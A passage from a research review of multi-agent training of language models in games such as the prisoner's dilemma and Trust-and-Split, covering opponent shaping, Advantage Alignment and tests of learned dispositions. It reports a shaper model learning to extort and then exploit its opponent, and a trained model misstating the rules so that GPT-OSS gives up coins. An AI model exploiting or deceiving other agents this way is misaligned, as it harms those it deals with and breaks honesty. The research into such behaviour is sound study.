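| I, X | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

The differences between the first and second columns, and between the third and fourth, show how the model responds to its opponent. With the labels I and X, the opponent's cooperation raises the model's own cooperation from 0.24 to 0.34 if the model defected in the previous round. This increase of 0.10 is the largest in the table, but it is well short of the one third needed to make cooperating worthwhile for the opponent. In three of the six comparisons, the model cooperates less after the opponent has cooperated. The model may cooperate often, but it gives a selfish opponent no reason to cooperate.

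### A player that shapes the other's learning

Garcia Segura and colleagues turned one of the two models into a shaper by changing when it learned and what it could observe. Each trial consisted of five consecutive 20-round games. The naive learner updated its weights after every game, but the shaper updated only after all five, using its total reward over the 100 rounds. If the shaper's defections in the first game taught the opponent to defect in later games, the points the shaper lost as a result counted against those early defections.

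The shaper's prompt also listed how often each of the four outcomes had occurred so far in the trial, so the shaper could react to changes in the opponent's play without access to the opponent's weights or learning rule. The method, ShapeLLM, needs no second derivatives.

The table shows the average points per round after training. In the last game, the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6.

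| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Modified prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, such scores are possible only if the shaper defected while its opponent cooperated in at least 96 per cent of rounds. The shaper reached this point in three phases:

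1. Both players cooperated often at first, and the shaper sharply reduced its own cooperation.
2. It then held its cooperation at a stable level, which kept the opponent cooperating.
3. Finally, it slowly reduced its cooperation until it exploited the opponent almost completely.

The second phase resembles extortion, a strategy that rewards the other player's cooperation just enough to keep it going, while taking the larger share. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) reports that agents that account for an opponent's learning discover extortion when they train against naive learners, even if they start by always defecting.

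In the third phase, the shaper scored 3.96 points a round, more than extortion could achieve. The opponent could have secured at least 1 point a round by always defecting. To give a fully cooperative opponent that much, the shaper would have had to cooperate in a third of the rounds, and would have earned only 3.67 points itself. The opponent had therefore failed to learn to defect, even though that option was always available and would have earned it more.

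A lack of exploration probably explains this failure, since a player that almost always cooperates rarely finds out that defecting earns a higher reward. When Garcia Segura and colleagues reversed the order of the moves in the prompt, both models started out cooperating about 99 per cent of the time, and in some runs their play never changed. The researchers had to add a bonus for varied play before shaping worked. A naive learner that explored more might avoid being exploited, but the researchers did not test this.

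### How robust is the shaping?

The shaper earned at least 3.95 points against three opponents that initially cooperated about 75, 50 and 25 per cent of the time. The opponents that started out more cooperative earned 0.01 points, slightly less than the 0.07 earned by the least cooperative one. The shaper cut its own cooperation faster against them, whereas less cooperative opponents seem to have needed encouragement for longer first.

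The shaper's advantage was smaller, at 3.50 points to 0.53, when the prompt showed the payoffs as a table. Longer games of 50 or 100 rounds made almost no difference.

Garcia Segura and colleagues also gave one of two naive learners a count of earlier outcomes, reset after each game. Both players still ended up defecting, so extra information within a game was not enough to prevent mutual defection. The learner with the count had neither the shaper's longer memory nor its longer reward horizon, so this test does not separate the effects of the two.

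The researchers adjusted the shaper's training settings for different games and opponents. They showed that a shaper can exploit each of these opponents after suitable tuning, but not that a single shaper can exploit them all. This exploitation also requires an opponent that keeps training on its games with the shaper. A deployed model with frozen weights would not be vulnerable in the same way, but one that continues to learn from its interactions might be.

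### Shaping towards cooperation

Whether shaping harms the other player depends on whether the shaper can gain by exploiting them. In the stag hunt, each player got 4 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector got 3 and the cooperator 0. Two naive learners settled on mutual defection in nine runs out of ten, which gives the average of 1.30. When one player was a shaper, every run reached mutual cooperation. Exploiting the other player earned less than mutual cooperation, so the shaper only had to lead its opponent away from mutual defection, which was worse for both.

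The modified prisoner's dilemma is harder, because the opponent's payoffs still favour defection in every round. The shaper now gets 6 points for mutual cooperation and only 4 for defecting against a cooperator, so it benefits from keeping the opponent cooperative and cooperating in return. If the opponent defects, however, the shaper still does better by defecting, with 1 point instead of 0. It can therefore both reward cooperation and punish defection. All runs reached mutual cooperation. The shaper scored 5.88 a round with the bonus, or about 3 in the original game's points, close to its opponent's 2.86.

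Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered giving the shaper the sum of both players' points as its reward. This moved the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and the opponent defects. The utilitarian reward favours cooperation even with a defector, while the opponent still gains by exploiting the shaper. Together they score 4 points, although mutual cooperation would bring 6.

A far-sighted shaper with this reward could in principle do better by retaliating. Each retaliation would lower the joint score by 2 points in that round, but could raise it by the same amount in every later round if the opponent learned to cooperate as a result. The bonus for mutual cooperation makes retaliation much easier to learn, because it favours retaliating even within a single round.

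### Three games that end in greed

Piche and colleagues tested naive training on more models and on games that involve more than two moves. They used GRPO, with one set of weights playing both sides. Each side still learned as if the other's policy were fixed. All three games lasted ten rounds:

- **Prisoner's dilemma:** the version that pays 5 points to a lone defector. The prompt called the moves A and B and did not name the game.
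- **Split No-Comm:** two players divide hats, books and balls without exchanging messages. An item is worth either 1 or 10 points to each player, and both know all the values. At least one kind of item is worth more to one player than to the other.
- **Trust-and-Split:** the game described earlier, in which private hands determine whether a coin is worth 1 or 10 points to each player. They divide ten coins, and each can send one message first.

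In both splitting games, each player requests an amount, and if the requests add up to more than is available, each gets a share in proportion to its request. Their combined payoff is highest when each item goes to the player who values it more, and chance evens out who benefits over time.

The dilemma is easiest to see in Trust-and-Split. The next table gives the expected points per round for fair and greedy players, with the first player's points listed first. A fair player asks for all ten coins when they are worth 10 to it and for none when they are worth 1, while a greedy player always asks for all ten.

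| | Other player is fair | Other player is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| First player is fair | 50, 50 | 25, 52.5 |
| First player is greedy | 52.5, 25 | 27.5, 27.5 |

Whatever the other player does, acting greedily gains a player only 2.5 points and lowers the other's score by 25. The game therefore has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma.

Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with between 4 and 8 billion parameters. Every family ended at the greedy payoff level in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models started above that level and gradually fell to it. In the splitting games, the Qwen models briefly earned more before collapsing into greedy play, while Llama and Gemma started with low scores and went straight to greedy play.

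In Split No-Comm, the models learned to request the maximum amount of every item, including items the other player valued more. In Trust-and-Split, they sent each other honest messages about their hands but then requested all the coins. Honest messages are poor evidence that a player is cooperative, since a player that intends to take everything may have nothing to gain from lying.

In Trust-and-Split, the outcome depended on the reward. When both players were rewarded with the sum of their points, the same kind of training produced models that earned the maximum possible with each other. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' variant, only one player had this reward, which is why the cooperation was one-sided.

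### How far do the GRPO results speak for PPO?

Piche and colleagues multiplied each token's contribution to the training objective by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the games were played, capped at 2. They used this capped ratio instead of PPO clipping, and they trained without a value head. In the prisoner's dilemma, they also used no KL penalty.

None of this is likely to explain the defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Garcia Segura and colleagues got the same result using PPO with a value head, clipping and a KL penalty, and Foerster and colleagues got it with exact gradients. The three methods compute the gradient differently, but all of them raise a player's own total reward without accounting for the effect on the other player's learning.

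The case is weaker for the splitting games because it rests on GRPO alone. The KL penalty could matter more there than the choice of algorithm. Piche and colleagues divided rewards by 100 and used a KL coefficient of 0.001, so the 2.5 points a player gains by being greedy in a round of Trust-and-Split became 0.025, or 25 times the coefficient. With the same scaling and a fixed coefficient of 0.2, the value at which Garcia Segura and colleagues started, the gain would be only an eighth of the coefficient. A model that began by sharing fairly might then change little. PPO's value head would also have to predict rewards that depend on free-text messages, which could make training unstable. It is reasonable to expect greedy play from PPO if the penalty is weak and training succeeds, but only a direct comparison can confirm this.

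### Can more varied opponents prevent mutual defection?

Naive training does not always end in defection, though it did when Weis and colleagues trained two players only against each other. The players were small sequence models, which are networks that process the whole history of a game, and they played prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. The study used two training methods, and these players learned with A2C, a standard one that, like PPO, uses a learned value estimate.

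The researchers then had each player spend half its games against opponents with fixed, randomly chosen strategies. Each strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The players had to infer which opponent they were facing from the moves alone. With this mixture, the two learners came to cooperate with each other under either training method. When the researchers identified the opponent for them, the learners defected again.

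Weis and colleagues attribute this to players adapting within a game. Because their opponents vary, players must find out what each one responds to, but adapting in this way leaves them open to extortion. Training therefore rewards players for trying to extort each other, which draws them away from constant defection. When two extorting players meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

The researchers tested the steps separately with their second training method. A new player learned to extort a frozen, adaptive one, and two players that had learned extortion became more cooperative when they trained together. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* describes a similar pattern, in which learning-aware agents escaped mutual defection only when their group included naive learners.

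It is uncertain whether this would work for language models trained with PPO. The naive learners of Garcia Segura and colleagues saw only the previous round, which gave them very little information for identifying an opponent. Piche and colleagues added limited variety by having the model play some games against earlier versions of itself. This did not lead to cooperation without the additional Advantage Alignment term, which accounts for the opponent's learning. But earlier versions of a model that is becoming greedy are probably much more alike than randomly chosen strategies, so the experiment does not rule out that a wider range of opponents would help.

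## Can training produce a cooperator that is hard to exploit?

The simplest way to train a cooperator is to reward it with the sum of both players' points, but the result is easy to exploit. Piche and colleagues trained models this way in Trust-and-Split, the coin game with messages and private hands. These cooperators earned 49.9 points a round with each other, almost the maximum of 50. Against greedy models, which were trained on their own points, they earned only 17.5, while the greedy models earned 50.6. The cooperators would have done better by being greedy too, since two greedy models earn 27.5 each. Even a fair player who never retaliates should earn 25 against a greedy one, so the cooperators presumably gave up coins in some rounds when the coins were worth more to them than to the greedy models.

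Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found the same weakness in small neural networks that they trained with PPO to negotiate over items. Networks trained on the players' summed rewards did well with each other but never learned to retaliate, and networks trained on their own rewards exploited them. One would expect this weakness from a utilitarian reward. The networks also had little experience of persistent greed, because their training partners had the same reward.

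To be hard to exploit, a cooperator has to make exploitation unprofitable, as tit for tat does. Tennant and colleagues used a mixed reward that produced something close to tit for tat, but a designer must first define which moves count as betrayal, which is difficult in a negotiation with free-text messages. Advantage Alignment is designed to produce reciprocity using only the players' scores.

### From opponent shaping to Advantage Alignment

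The method descends from LOLA, the opponent-shaping rule of Foerster and colleagues, who also ran an early test of whether a shaper can itself be exploited. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Two naive learners averaged −1.99 a round, and two LOLA players −1.04. When a LOLA player met a naive learner, the LOLA player averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Each player therefore did better by switching to LOLA, whichever rule the other used. A more elaborate player that anticipated LOLA's updates averaged −1.17 against LOLA, worse than an ordinary LOLA player's −1.04. This result rules out only one kind of attacker, and Foerster and colleagues left attacks by wider search methods for later work.

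LOLA has two drawbacks besides the computation it requires. It needs the opponent's weights, or an estimate of them from the opponent's play. In a game of collecting coloured coins, LOLA players took coins of their own colour, the cooperative choice, about 80 per cent of the time when they knew the weights and about 60 per cent when they had to estimate them. LOLA also assumes that the opponent is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA players meet. According to *COLA* (2022), each player then acts as if it could shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped itself.

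Duque and colleagues avoid using the weights by borrowing an assumption from *LOQA* (2024), that the opponent chooses each move with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward the opponent can expect after that move. To make a helpful move more likely, a player must then make it more rewarding for the opponent, which the player can do only through its own later moves. The player should favour moves that raise the opponent's score after the opponent has raised the player's, and moves that lower it after the opponent has lowered the player's.

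In the PPO objective, this means replacing the advantage Aₜ with a modified one:

A*ₜ = Aₜ + βγ · Bₜ · (γ · Aₜ₋₁ + γ² · Aₜ₋₂ + …)

Aₜ and Bₜ are the player's and the opponent's advantages in round t. The bracket adds up the player's past advantages, and the discount factor γ gives older ones less weight. β sets the strength of the new term and is unrelated to the KL penalty. Clipping works as before, and the update requires no second derivatives. Piche and colleagues use the same modified advantage with their version of GRPO. Their Trust-and-Split runs each took about 48 hours on one graphics processor, with or without the extra term.

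### A two-round example

Suppose two players play two rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of Tennant and colleagues, and both still cooperate half the time, whatever has happened. Each expects 2 points a round, so a player's advantage in a round is its points minus 2. For simplicity, β and γ are both 1.

Suppose both players cooperated in round one, giving the model an advantage of 3 − 2 = +1, and the opponent cooperates again in round two. If the model also cooperates, both players have an advantage of +1, and the modified advantage is 1 + 1 × 1 = 2. If the model defects, its own advantage is +2 and the opponent's is −2, so the modified advantage is 2 + 1 × (−2) = 0. The modified version therefore favours cooperation by 2, whereas ordinary PPO would favour defection by 1.

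Cooperating in round two lowers the model's score by 1 and raises the opponent's by 3. The modified advantage of cooperating is therefore higher than that of defecting by 3A₁ − 1, where A₁ is the model's advantage in round one. The table gives this difference for each possible first round.

| Model's move in round one | Opponent's move in round one | Model's advantage in round one | Gain from cooperating in round two | Better move in round two |
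|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | +1 | +2 | Cooperate |
| Defect | Cooperate | +2 | +5 | Cooperate |
| Cooperate | Defect | −2 | −7 | Defect |
| Defect | Defect | −1 | −4 | Defect |

The last column is tit for tat, although the formula has no explicit term for cooperation or betrayal. The opponent's move changes the model's score by 3 and the model's own move changes it by only 1, so the sign of A₁ depends on the opponent's move.

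In round one there are no earlier moves to respond to, so the model learns from its ordinary PPO advantage. Defection earns more in that round, but when the opponent reciprocates in round two, a player that counts rewards from the whole game learns to cooperate out of self-interest.

Cooperating in round two never benefits the player within the game, because no round follows. Its purpose is to change how the opponent learns. An opponent that cooperated in round one and then received cooperation has a higher total score than one that did not, so its next update makes early cooperation more likely.

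The new term multiplies two advantages, which makes it sensitive to the size of the payoffs. Doubling every payoff doubles the ordinary advantage but quadruples the new term, so a β that works in one game may be far too weak or too strong in another. Even with rescaled rewards, Piche and colleagues needed β values of 0.5, 1 and 2 in their three games.

Duque and colleagues trained small recurrent networks that learned a policy close to tit for tat in 16-round prisoner's dilemmas, with results averaged over ten seeds.

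### Why the model also plays its earlier versions

Duque and colleagues prove that Advantage Alignment's extra term disappears at a Nash equilibrium, because no move the players actually make there is better or worse than expected. They present this as a benefit, since the method will not push players away from a stable outcome. But constant mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, so Advantage Alignment does not help a pair that has settled into defecting every time.

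Because the same weights control both players, a model that becomes greedier also faces a greedier opponent. Piche and colleagues therefore replace one player in half of the games with an earlier version of the model from a buffer. An earlier version may still cooperate occasionally, which gives the current model both good and bad experiences to respond to. Storing these versions takes little space because each is a LoRA adapter with about 0.1 per cent as many weights as the full model.

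### What the trained models learned

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with eight seeds in each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated with themselves and with a player that always cooperates. Against a player that always defects, they lost a little by cooperating in the first round. With this version's payoffs, a perfect tit-for-tat player would earn 0.9 points a round over ten rounds against this opponent, compared with 1 for defecting throughout.

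The next table shows the average points per round in the two splitting games. In Split No-Comm, the cooperators and greedy players followed fixed scripts. In Trust-and-Split, the cooperators were models trained on summed rewards, and the greedy players were models trained on their own rewards. The first player's points come first.

| First player and second player | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
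|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment and itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy player | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Cooperator and greedy player | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Greedy player and itself | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

Against greedy players, the Advantage Alignment models scored at most 1.3 points less than a greedy player would have, while the unconditional cooperators scored 14.2 and 10 points less. When playing each other, the Advantage Alignment models earned much more than greedy players, but less than the best possible result (50 in Trust-and-Split and about 128 in Split No-Comm).

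Two of the eight runs in each splitting game ended in greedy play, so these averages do not describe a typical run. If those two scored like ordinary greedy models, the other six averaged about 119 in Split No-Comm and 46 in Trust-and-Split when paired with themselves, which is close to full cooperation.

Piche and colleagues describe the models as partly exploitative towards cooperators. By the same calculation, the six successful runs in Trust-and-Split would have earned about 43 points with cooperators, who would have earned about 44, so the two greedy runs could account for all of the exploitation in that game. In Split No-Comm, the six successful runs would still have earned more than the cooperators, about 131 points to 114.

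The model can be expected to exploit a partner that never retaliates somewhat, because the ordinary part of the advantage still rewards it for its own points and such a partner gives it no selfish reason to hold back. Advantage Alignment therefore produces a different kind of cooperator than the utilitarian or deontological reward does, one that may cooperate only as long as the other player can respond.

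### Which parts of the method matter

Piche and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and ran each version with three seeds. The table gives the average points per round when the trained model plays itself.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No earlier versions as opponents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
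| No group baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| No Advantage Alignment term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Only the Advantage Alignment term mattered in all three games. Without it, every run became greedy, even with earlier versions as opponents.

The buffer of earlier versions made a clear difference only in Split No-Comm, where all three runs without it ended at the greedy level. If each run had a one in four chance of turning greedy regardless of the buffer, all three would do so about once in 64 attempts. In Trust-and-Split, the models did just as well without the buffer, and their results varied less. Piche and colleagues conclude that the parts complement each other, but the buffer may be necessary only in games where self-play quickly becomes uniform.

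### Can a selfish model learn to exploit it?

A fixed greedy opponent is an easy test, because a more skilful opponent might find a weakness that a greedy one misses. Piche and colleagues therefore froze a model and trained a new Qwen model to earn as many points as possible against it in Trust-and-Split. The new model learned with naive GRPO, so it could discover any strategy that raised its score.

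They first froze OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B and set it to reason only briefly. After roughly 50 training steps, the new model began to exploit it, and the gap between their scores kept growing in the combined results from three seeds. Sometimes the new model misstated the rules. For example, when it held scissors against rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock, so it valued the coins more and GPT-OSS should ask for less. GPT-OSS accepted such proposals and used its reasoning for arithmetic instead of checking the claim. A single run against OpenAI's GPT-5 nano gave a similar result after about 150 steps.

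Against frozen Advantage Alignment models, the new model learned to cooperate instead, on average over eight seeds. This is the more informative half of the result, because a model that always asks for every coin is also hard to exploit, but a selfish opponent would learn to be greedy with it. Here the new model found no better strategy than cooperation, so the frozen model's play must have made cooperation more rewarding than greed.

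Training a cooperator that is hard to exploit is fairly easy in Trust-and-Split, because a greedy player gains only 2.5 points and loses 25 if the other player replies greedily. Cooperation is therefore the better choice if greed raises the chance of a greedy reply by more than one tenth. In the prisoner's dilemma of Tennant and colleagues, the threshold is one third. A model that retaliates unreliably could therefore be hard to exploit in Trust-and-Split but exploitable in a game where greed gains more.

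The comparison with GPT-OSS is also hard to interpret because the Advantage Alignment models had trained on this game for many hours, while GPT-OSS had no game training and little time to reason. Part of its weakness may be unfamiliarity with the rules, which longer reasoning or a warning about false claims might correct. A failed attempt to exploit a model only shows that one learning method, starting from one small model, did not find a better strategy. Piche and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no worst-case guarantee.

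### Is a prompt enough?

Piche and colleagues also told the untrained Qwen model to play tit for tat, with prompts that spelled out how to do so in each game. In Trust-and-Split, for example, the model was to cooperate by telling the truth about its hand and leaving the coins to the player who valued them more, and to retaliate for one round after a lie or a greedy request.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the prompted model behaved much like tit for tat, so eight training runs achieved little that a few sentences of prompting could not, at least in the model's moves. In the two splitting games, the prompted model did not cooperate reliably. These games are harder because the model has to compare values, calculate a fair request, judge whether the other player kept to the rule and remember to forgive, rather than just copy the other player's last move.

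A larger model might follow the same instructions without trouble, so this result is stronger evidence about a model with 7 billion parameters than about prompting in general. Unlike Advantage Alignment, prompting also requires someone to define cooperation for every game in advance. But it needs no training and no information about the opponent's rewards.

### Where the method fails

The failed runs had a technical cause as well as a game-theoretic one. The probabilities that the software computed while generating text gradually stopped matching those it used for training. The updates then became unreliable, the models drifted from the required answer format, and repeated attempts to get a valid answer slowed training. Better software might therefore fix some of these runs, though it would not help a pair of models that had settled into mutual greed.

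The results also depend on one model family. Piche and colleagues tried Olmo 3 7B Instruct, another open model, in Trust-and-Split using the settings chosen for Qwen. In all three seeds, its choices became much more random after roughly 400 training steps, and its output stopped making sense. Because they did not tune the settings for Olmo, this is weak evidence about whether the method could work there, but it suggests that other teams should expect some trial and error.

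The weight β needs careful tuning. If it is too small, the model becomes greedy, as in naive training. If it is too large, the extra term overwhelms the ordinary advantage, and Piche and colleagues found that models could then increase the term by making their own advantages negative. Because the product of two negative numbers is positive, a model that does badly and then harms its opponent can still get a high modified advantage.

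Training also requires the opponent's advantages, and therefore its rewards. A developer knows these rewards when training a model against copies of itself, but not when the opponent is another company's agent, so the model cannot learn directly from games with that agent. The finished model does not need this information to play.

All the language model experiments involve two players. For games with more players, Duque and colleagues multiply a player's past advantages by the sum of everyone else's current advantages. This sum does not identify who caused the harm, so it gives no direct incentive to punish that player and spare the others.

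Small networks have done well in larger groups, though not always by cooperating in the usual sense. Duque and colleagues trained seven agents to harvest apples from bushes that stop regrowing if the agents pick them bare. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a baseline agent trained to exploit others scores 1, the best Advantage Alignment agent scored 1.63 with two exploiters in the group. No other method exceeded 0.94. But the 1.63 came from the best of ten seeds, and the agents from that seed guarded their own bushes and attacked anyone who came near. With a higher β, agents in most runs learned to leave some apples on every bush, which was better for the group.

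In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a simulated economy with five companies and three investors, where companies can spend money on limiting climate change. The agents ended with more total wealth than agents trained with PPO, including PPO agents with strong incentives to invest responsibly. The researchers first had to make climate spending 70 times as effective as in the original simulation, because otherwise the game was hardly a dilemma.

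These studies share several authors with the work on language models. As of December 2026, no independent team appears to have published a replication of Piche and colleagues' results.

### Methods that need less information

Some newer methods do without the opponent's rewards, among them the training against varied opponents that Weis and colleagues used.

In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026), each player learns a function that predicts its own reward for any pair of moves. It then estimates the other player's reward by swapping the two moves and applying the same function. With the payoffs of Tennant and colleagues, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 to the player and an estimated 3 to the other. Defecting against a cooperator is worth 4 to the player and an estimated 0 to the other. Adding the two values gives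 6 for cooperation and 4 for defection, the same as the utilitarian reward.

Subtracting the second value instead gives 0 for cooperation and 4 for defection, which favours hurting the other player. The method trains one policy on the sum and another on the difference. The player then switches between them based on a running measure of how cooperative the opponent has been. This builds reciprocity into the method, whereas in Advantage Alignment it has to emerge during training.

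Morri and colleagues report that a single player of this kind, even with its weights frozen, can lead ordinary learners to cooperate where they would otherwise defect. The shaper of Garcia Segura and colleagues instead used its influence to exploit its opponent. The swap only makes sense if both players have the same moves and rank the outcomes in the same way (the exact payoffs may differ), so it would not work for a buyer and a seller. The method covers only two players so far, and Morri and colleagues did not test it on language models.

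Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, address free-riding in teams. In their games, all players receive a shared reward and each pays for its own effort. During training, a player prepares for a partner somewhat worse than the real one:

risk-adjusted score = lowest value over p of [ U(x, p) + KL(p, y) / τ ]

U(x, p) is the player's expected score when it uses policy x and its partner uses p, and y is the partner's actual policy. The KL term limits how far the imagined partner can differ from the real one, and a larger τ allows a greater difference. A player that relies on its partner's effort does badly when the imagined partner stops working, so it learns to contribute. Qu and colleagues prove that in two-player games of this kind, strong enough risk aversion rules out any given gap between the players' efforts.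 They built the idea into PPO-style training and ran a small test with language models working together.

Qu and colleagues' method does not solve the prisoner's dilemma, even though the game fits their description. Tennant and colleagues' payoffs are equivalent to a shared reward of 1 point plus 3 for every cooperator, with a private cost of 4 for cooperating. Defecting earns 1 point more against any partner, so preparing for a worse partner does not change the choice in a single round. Mutual defection is also not free-riding by Qu and colleagues' definition, because both players make the same effort, namely none. The method may make a model a more dependable teammate, but it gives a selfish opponent no reason to cooperate.

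## How is a trained policy checked against its intended disposition?

Researchers can check what a model has learned by using situations in which a model with the intended disposition would choose a different move from one that had learned something else. Training on one game provides few of these situations. A model that cooperates in every round of the prisoner's dilemma earns the highest utilitarian reward it can through its own moves, and it never breaks the deontological rule against defecting on a cooperator. Against tit for tat, it also plays almost exactly as a far-sighted selfish player would. Researchers cannot tell from its training reward which of these dispositions it has, or whether it has only learned to answer "action1".

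Several different policies can obey the deontological rule perfectly. The previous round has four possible outcomes, so a player that remembers only that round and never randomises has 2⁴ = 16 possible policies. The rule determines the move only after the two outcomes in which the other player cooperated, so four of the 16 policies obey it. These include unconditional cooperation, tit for tat, and the policy that Pal and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4, which defected only after the other player had exploited it.

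Longer games do not necessarily make a model's strategy easier to identify. Suppose a model cooperates in all ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. This record fits unconditional cooperation, tit for tat and Grim. It also fits win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, compared five commercial models' play in ten-round games to four standard strategies. Because several strategies often fit the same game, they report only which one the play most resembles.

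### The move after each situation

The simplest check is to count how often a model cooperates after its opponent cooperates and how often it does so after its opponent defects. Tennant and colleagues grouped their models' test answers this way and put illegal output in separate groups. Each model played ten games of five rounds against an opponent that moved at random, so about half the prompts showed the opponent cooperating and half showed it defecting.

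This was enough to tell the two moral models apart. The deontological models almost never defected after cooperation but mostly defected after defection, while the utilitarian models cooperated in both cases.

The test was small. For each reward, five models made 50 moves each, which gives about 125 moves after cooperation in each game. Even if none of these moves had broken the rule, the true violation rate could be as high as 2.4 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence, treating the moves as independent).

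A random opponent also doesn't produce every situation, because each situation includes the model's own last move. A model that always cooperates sees a prompt in which it has just defected only at the start of a game, when the previous round is made up, which accounts for about 5 of its 50 moves. This could matter, since Han and colleagues found that a model's next move generally depended more on its own last move than on its partner's.

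Researchers can avoid the problem by writing the history into the prompt instead of waiting for it to arise in play. Pal and colleagues did this for a single previous round. In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, Chojnacki (2025) used all 64 possible three-round histories and recorded the probability of defecting in the fourth round.

The wording of the prompt may matter more with some opponents than with others, and *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) describes a way to test this. A model plays ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against tit for tat, a random player, a constant cooperator and a constant defector, while the researchers vary the story around the game, the description of the model's persona and the format of the history. For each change of wording, they average the absolute size of its effect over the four opponents, so that a 20-percentage-point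 rise in cooperation against one opponent and a 20-point fall against another don't cancel out.

### New labels, swapped labels and reordered tables

A model that has learned the structure of a game should play the same way whatever the moves are called. Tennant and colleagues therefore tested their models with "action3" for cooperating and "action4" for defecting. The models followed the same strategies as they had with the training labels. They also made very similar choices when the prompt described the payoffs in sentences instead of a table.

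But a model could pass the test with "action3" and "action4" by always choosing the first label, or always the second, because these labels come in the same order as "action1" and "action2", both numerically and in the payoff table. Two further tests removed part of this shared order, and the models failed both.

In the first test, Tennant and colleagues brought back the training labels with their meanings swapped, so that "action2" stood for cooperating. The selfish models kept choosing "action2" and so looked very moral, while the models trained with moral rewards looked worse. In the second test, they kept the new labels instead of the training ones but reversed the order of both the rows and the columns in the payoff table. The selfish models then cooperated as often as they had previously defected, and appeared more cooperative than the deontological and utilitarian models.

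The table compares these results with three simple rules that a selfish model could have learned. All three rules lead to defection in training and in the test with new labels.

| Possible rule | Training labels with swapped meanings | New labels with the table reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the move that earns more | Defect | Defect |
| Choose the higher-numbered label | Cooperate | Defect |
| Choose the label listed second in the table | Defect | Cooperate |
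| What the selfish models did | Mostly cooperated | Mostly cooperated |

None of the rules fits both results, and the rule based on payoffs fits neither. The models may have relied on the training labels when these appeared and on the order of the table when they did not. Reversing only the rows or only the columns made little difference, so the models probably used several cues together. Tennant and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the meaning of the training labels and could not reason about them in reverse. The results fit a simpler explanation equally well, that the models had associated a response with a label or a position and made little use of the payoffs.

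Labels with an ordinary meaning can have an even larger effect. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had copies of four open models play 50-round prisoner's dilemmas against each other. They changed the prompt step by step, removing the game's name, rescaling the payoffs and finally replacing the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square". The three larger models cooperated in 89 to 100 per cent of rounds at every step that kept the original words, but in only 36 to 52 per cent after the shapes replaced them.

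The smallest model, Llama-3-8B, cooperated in 2 per cent of rounds in the named game, but in about half when the same payoffs appeared as a neutral task with the same two words. An observer who saw only the named game would have wrongly called this model selfish and the other three generous.

### Changed payoffs

Researchers can change payoffs in ways that should or should not affect a model's play. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number should not affect it, because the incentives stay the same. Han and colleagues tried ten multipliers between 0.01 and 1,000 in 10,000 games. Cooperation changed substantially with the multiplier, often in opposite directions in different models.

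One result suggests that some models misunderstood the game. The prompt gave the payoffs as penalties and described each model as either selfish or cooperative. When no penalty was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more as selfish players than as cooperative ones. Two of them, Claude and Gemini, did the opposite when the penalties were larger.

Misreading the penalties as points could explain this. Before scaling, a player received a penalty of 10 for cooperating instead of 6 for defecting if the other player defected, and 2 instead of 0 if the other cooperated. A selfish model that treated these penalties as points would therefore cooperate. Han and colleagues verified that the games recorded the payoffs correctly, but this does not show that the models understood them. Asking the models directly which move earns more would help to distinguish misunderstanding from generosity.

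Whether rescaling the payoffs should change the behaviour of a model trained with PPO depends on the reward. The game, utilitarian and deontological rewards favour the same moves at any scale. The mixed reward of Tennant and colleagues can favour different moves because it combines points with a fixed penalty of 3 for defecting after the opponent has cooperated. At the original scale, defecting gains 1 point, so the penalty leaves it 2 points worse than cooperating. If every payoff is five times as large, defecting gains 5 points and is 2 points better despite the penalty. A model that weighs points against the penalty should then switch to defection, while one that has learned an absolute rule should not. Training at a single scale gives no reason to expect either result, so the test would reveal something about the model that can't be inferred from its reward.

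Passing a rescaling test is weak evidence by itself, because a model that ignores the payoffs will always pass. Tests that require the model to change its move are more demanding.

### Other games and moral regret

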